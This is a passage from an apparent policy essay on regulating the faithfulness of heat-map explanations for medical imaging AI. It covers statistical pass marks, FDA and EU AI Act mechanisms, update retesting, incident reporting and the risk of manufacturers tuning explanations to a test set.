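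A pass mark of no errors would fail many good maps. A map that was right 99% of the time would pass any one set only 55% of the time. Allowing one error in 93 cases gives the same 95% bound and would raise that map's chance of passing to 76%. The laboratory must choose between these designs before it starts. If it could add cases after seeing an error, weak maps would pass more often than the stated confidence allows.

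### What 59 correct cases leave unproved

The bound applies only to cases like the ones in the test. It would not cover a shortcut that nobody had thought to add, or one that affects the whole image, such as the type of scanner. It also would not cover a map that identifies a drain in healthy lungs but fails when the drain lies within trapped air, as it does in many real patients. The manufacturer would need to report separately what the map shows when the drain and the air would each set off the alarm on its own.

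The cases also have to be independent. If the laboratory pasted the same picture of a drain into 59 X-rays from one hospital, it would be testing almost the same case 59 times. It should use different patients, hospitals, drains and positions. Combining different types of drain can hide a weakness with one type. With 20 cases of each of three types and no errors, the lower bound for any single type would be only 86%.

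Each bound also has its own 5% risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident that both drain results hold, the laboratory would need 72 cases in each set, with no errors.

A faithful map does not make the classifier accurate or help doctors. A classifier that raised a false alarm for every drain could pass with a perfect map, but the laboratory would notice the false alarms during testing. If it had to add drains to 295 X-rays to find 59 in which the alarm sounded, then drains caused a false alarm in one in five of the edited X-rays. The label should include that figure, which may matter more to patients than the map's result. It is also the kind of performance evidence that critics of explanations want.

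### Powers that regulators already have

US and EU regulators could do much of this under existing law, but they would have to decide to use their powers this way.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Device description and labelling | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| Choose the test and pass mark | Special controls, recognised standards or a qualified development tool | Harmonised standards |
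| Test independently | The FDA can ask for more evidence, but the manufacturer normally supplies it | A notified body can ask for tests and, under the AI Act, run its own |
| Publish the result | Labelling and the public summary | Instructions for use |
| Retest after updates | A change control plan | Assessment of significant changes |
| Report failures | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Reports of serious incidents |

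In the United States, special controls would be the strongest option because they are binding. The FDA could use them to require manufacturers to test any explanation they present as the reason for an output. The agency can write such a control when it authorises a new type of device through the De Novo process. For existing types, such as software that diagnoses disease from X-rays, it would have to amend the regulation.

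The FDA could also endorse the test itself. Under its Medical Device Development Tools programme, it can qualify a method or set of materials for a stated purpose, and manufacturers can then use the tool without justifying it again in every submission. A collection of edited chest X-rays, with instructions for use and scoring, might be a candidate. Its stated purpose would have to be narrow, such as testing whether a heat map reveals chest drains that caused a false alarm.

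Manufacturers can already discuss new validation methods with the FDA, and its draft lifecycle guidance encourages them to do so early, through the Q-Submission Program. The guidance also encourages them to consider the technical standards the FDA recognises and to supply supporting documents if they declare that they meet one. If a standards body adopted a planted-cause test and the FDA recognised it, manufacturers would have a common procedure to follow.

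In the EU, the AI Act's documentation already has a place for the claim, the metric and the result, and a harmonised standard could specify the test. A notified body could then check that the manufacturer had followed the standard. But not every clinical system needs a notified body. Hummel and colleagues, for example, were unsure whether the intensive care tool they analysed was a medical device, but they concluded that its developer could assess it internally under the AI Act. They point out that the developer would then be acting as the regulator. For such products, a faithfulness test would be independent only if the law or the hospital's contract required an outside laboratory to run it.

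Their project also shows how developers might select an explanation method today. They held a workshop with clinicians, interviewed them and followed one on ward rounds to find out what users needed. They then considered SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and saliency maps, and described measures of complexity, faithfulness and sensitivity for choosing between them. This order makes sense because users' needs determine what the explanation has to show. The regime would add a pass mark, applied by someone other than the developer.

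### Updates and failures in use

A heat map can become unfaithful after an update even if nobody changes the code that draws it. Retraining might lead the classifier to rely on a feature that the map does not reveal. Hummel and colleagues plan to retrain their model regularly, and chose explanation methods that work with any neural network in case the model's design changes. That ensures the software can still produce an explanation after an update, but not that the explanation is still faithful.

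The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), offers a way to deal with this. A change control plan describes the updates a manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original submission. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

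For the collapsed-lung detector, the plan might allow yearly retraining on X-rays from new hospitals. The validation section would require the laboratory to repeat all three sets of tests on new cases, and the manufacturer could release the update only if the map still met the pass mark for its claim. The impact assessment would cover what happens if the classifier improves but the map gets worse. If the plan addressed only the classifier's accuracy, the manufacturer could follow it and still release a less faithful map without outside review.

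The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes do not trigger a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A notified body could therefore ask the provider to include the faithfulness retest in that description.

Failures in use are harder to detect. A doctor may notice that the AI's diagnosis is wrong without realising that the map also showed a false reason for it. Under the AI Act, hospitals that identify a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. To make these reports useful, the software could save the X-ray, version number, score and map whenever a doctor rejects its output. The manufacturer could then remove the suspected cause from the image to check whether the map was right. Existing incident rules focus mainly on harm to patients, so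 the regime would also need a duty to report false explanations that a doctor notices before a patient is harmed.

### Cost, access and tuning to the test

For this submission, the laboratory would need only a copy of the product that accepts edited X-rays and shows the alarm and the map, not the classifier's weights. That would protect the manufacturer's trade secrets, and a hospital could run a smaller version of the test before buying. Testing other claims requires more access. The tester needs the exact scores to check a list of feature contributions, and the model itself to randomise its weights. A manufacturer that refuses this access should not be able to make the claims that depend on it.

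Most of the cost would come from preparing realistic X-rays and having radiologists check them, since running a classifier on several hundred images is cheap. Manufacturers of similar products could share this cost by using the same laboratory and pool of images. The laboratory would still have to find out which added drains cause each product to flag an image, because every classifier responds differently.

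If the laboratory shares its test images, manufacturers may tune their maps to the test. For instance, a company could add a separate program that finds drains and paints them red. The set with irrelevant drains would expose a crude version of this, but a company that had seen the images could train its map to pass all three sets. The laboratory should therefore publish only examples, keep the test images secret, and replace them regularly.

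Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by chance. A map that is right 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing a single set. If the manufacturer could try ten times with new cases and report only the best result, that chance would rise to 39%. The laboratory should register every attempt before it begins and report all of them, and a manufacturer that fails should have to explain what it changed before trying again.

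### If manufacturers remove their explanations

The most serious objection is that manufacturers would remove their heat maps, since neither US nor EU law clearly requires them. Doctors could then lose explanations that help them. To limit this loss, the regime would let manufacturers keep a map supported by a localisation test or a reader study, as long as they do not present it as the reason for the output.

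But the on-screen notice may not work well. In the dog-breed experiment, warning people about misleading signals made them more cautious with only one of the three kinds of explanation. A doctor might ignore a notice that appears on every X-ray, and the MDR treats warnings as the last resort for reducing risk. The manufacturer should have to show that users understand the notice and do not treat the map as evidence of the model's reasoning. If users still treat the map that way, the manufacturer should redesign the display or remove the map.

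Removing an untested heat map would often be a small loss, because there is little evidence that ordinary heat maps protect doctors from the AI's mistakes. The loss would be greater if developers also stopped using explanations to look for shortcuts. To avoid that, a manufacturer could follow Ghassemi's suggestion of using explanations for audits. It could take the map off the doctor's screen, keep using it during development, and include evidence of its faithfulness in the technical file.
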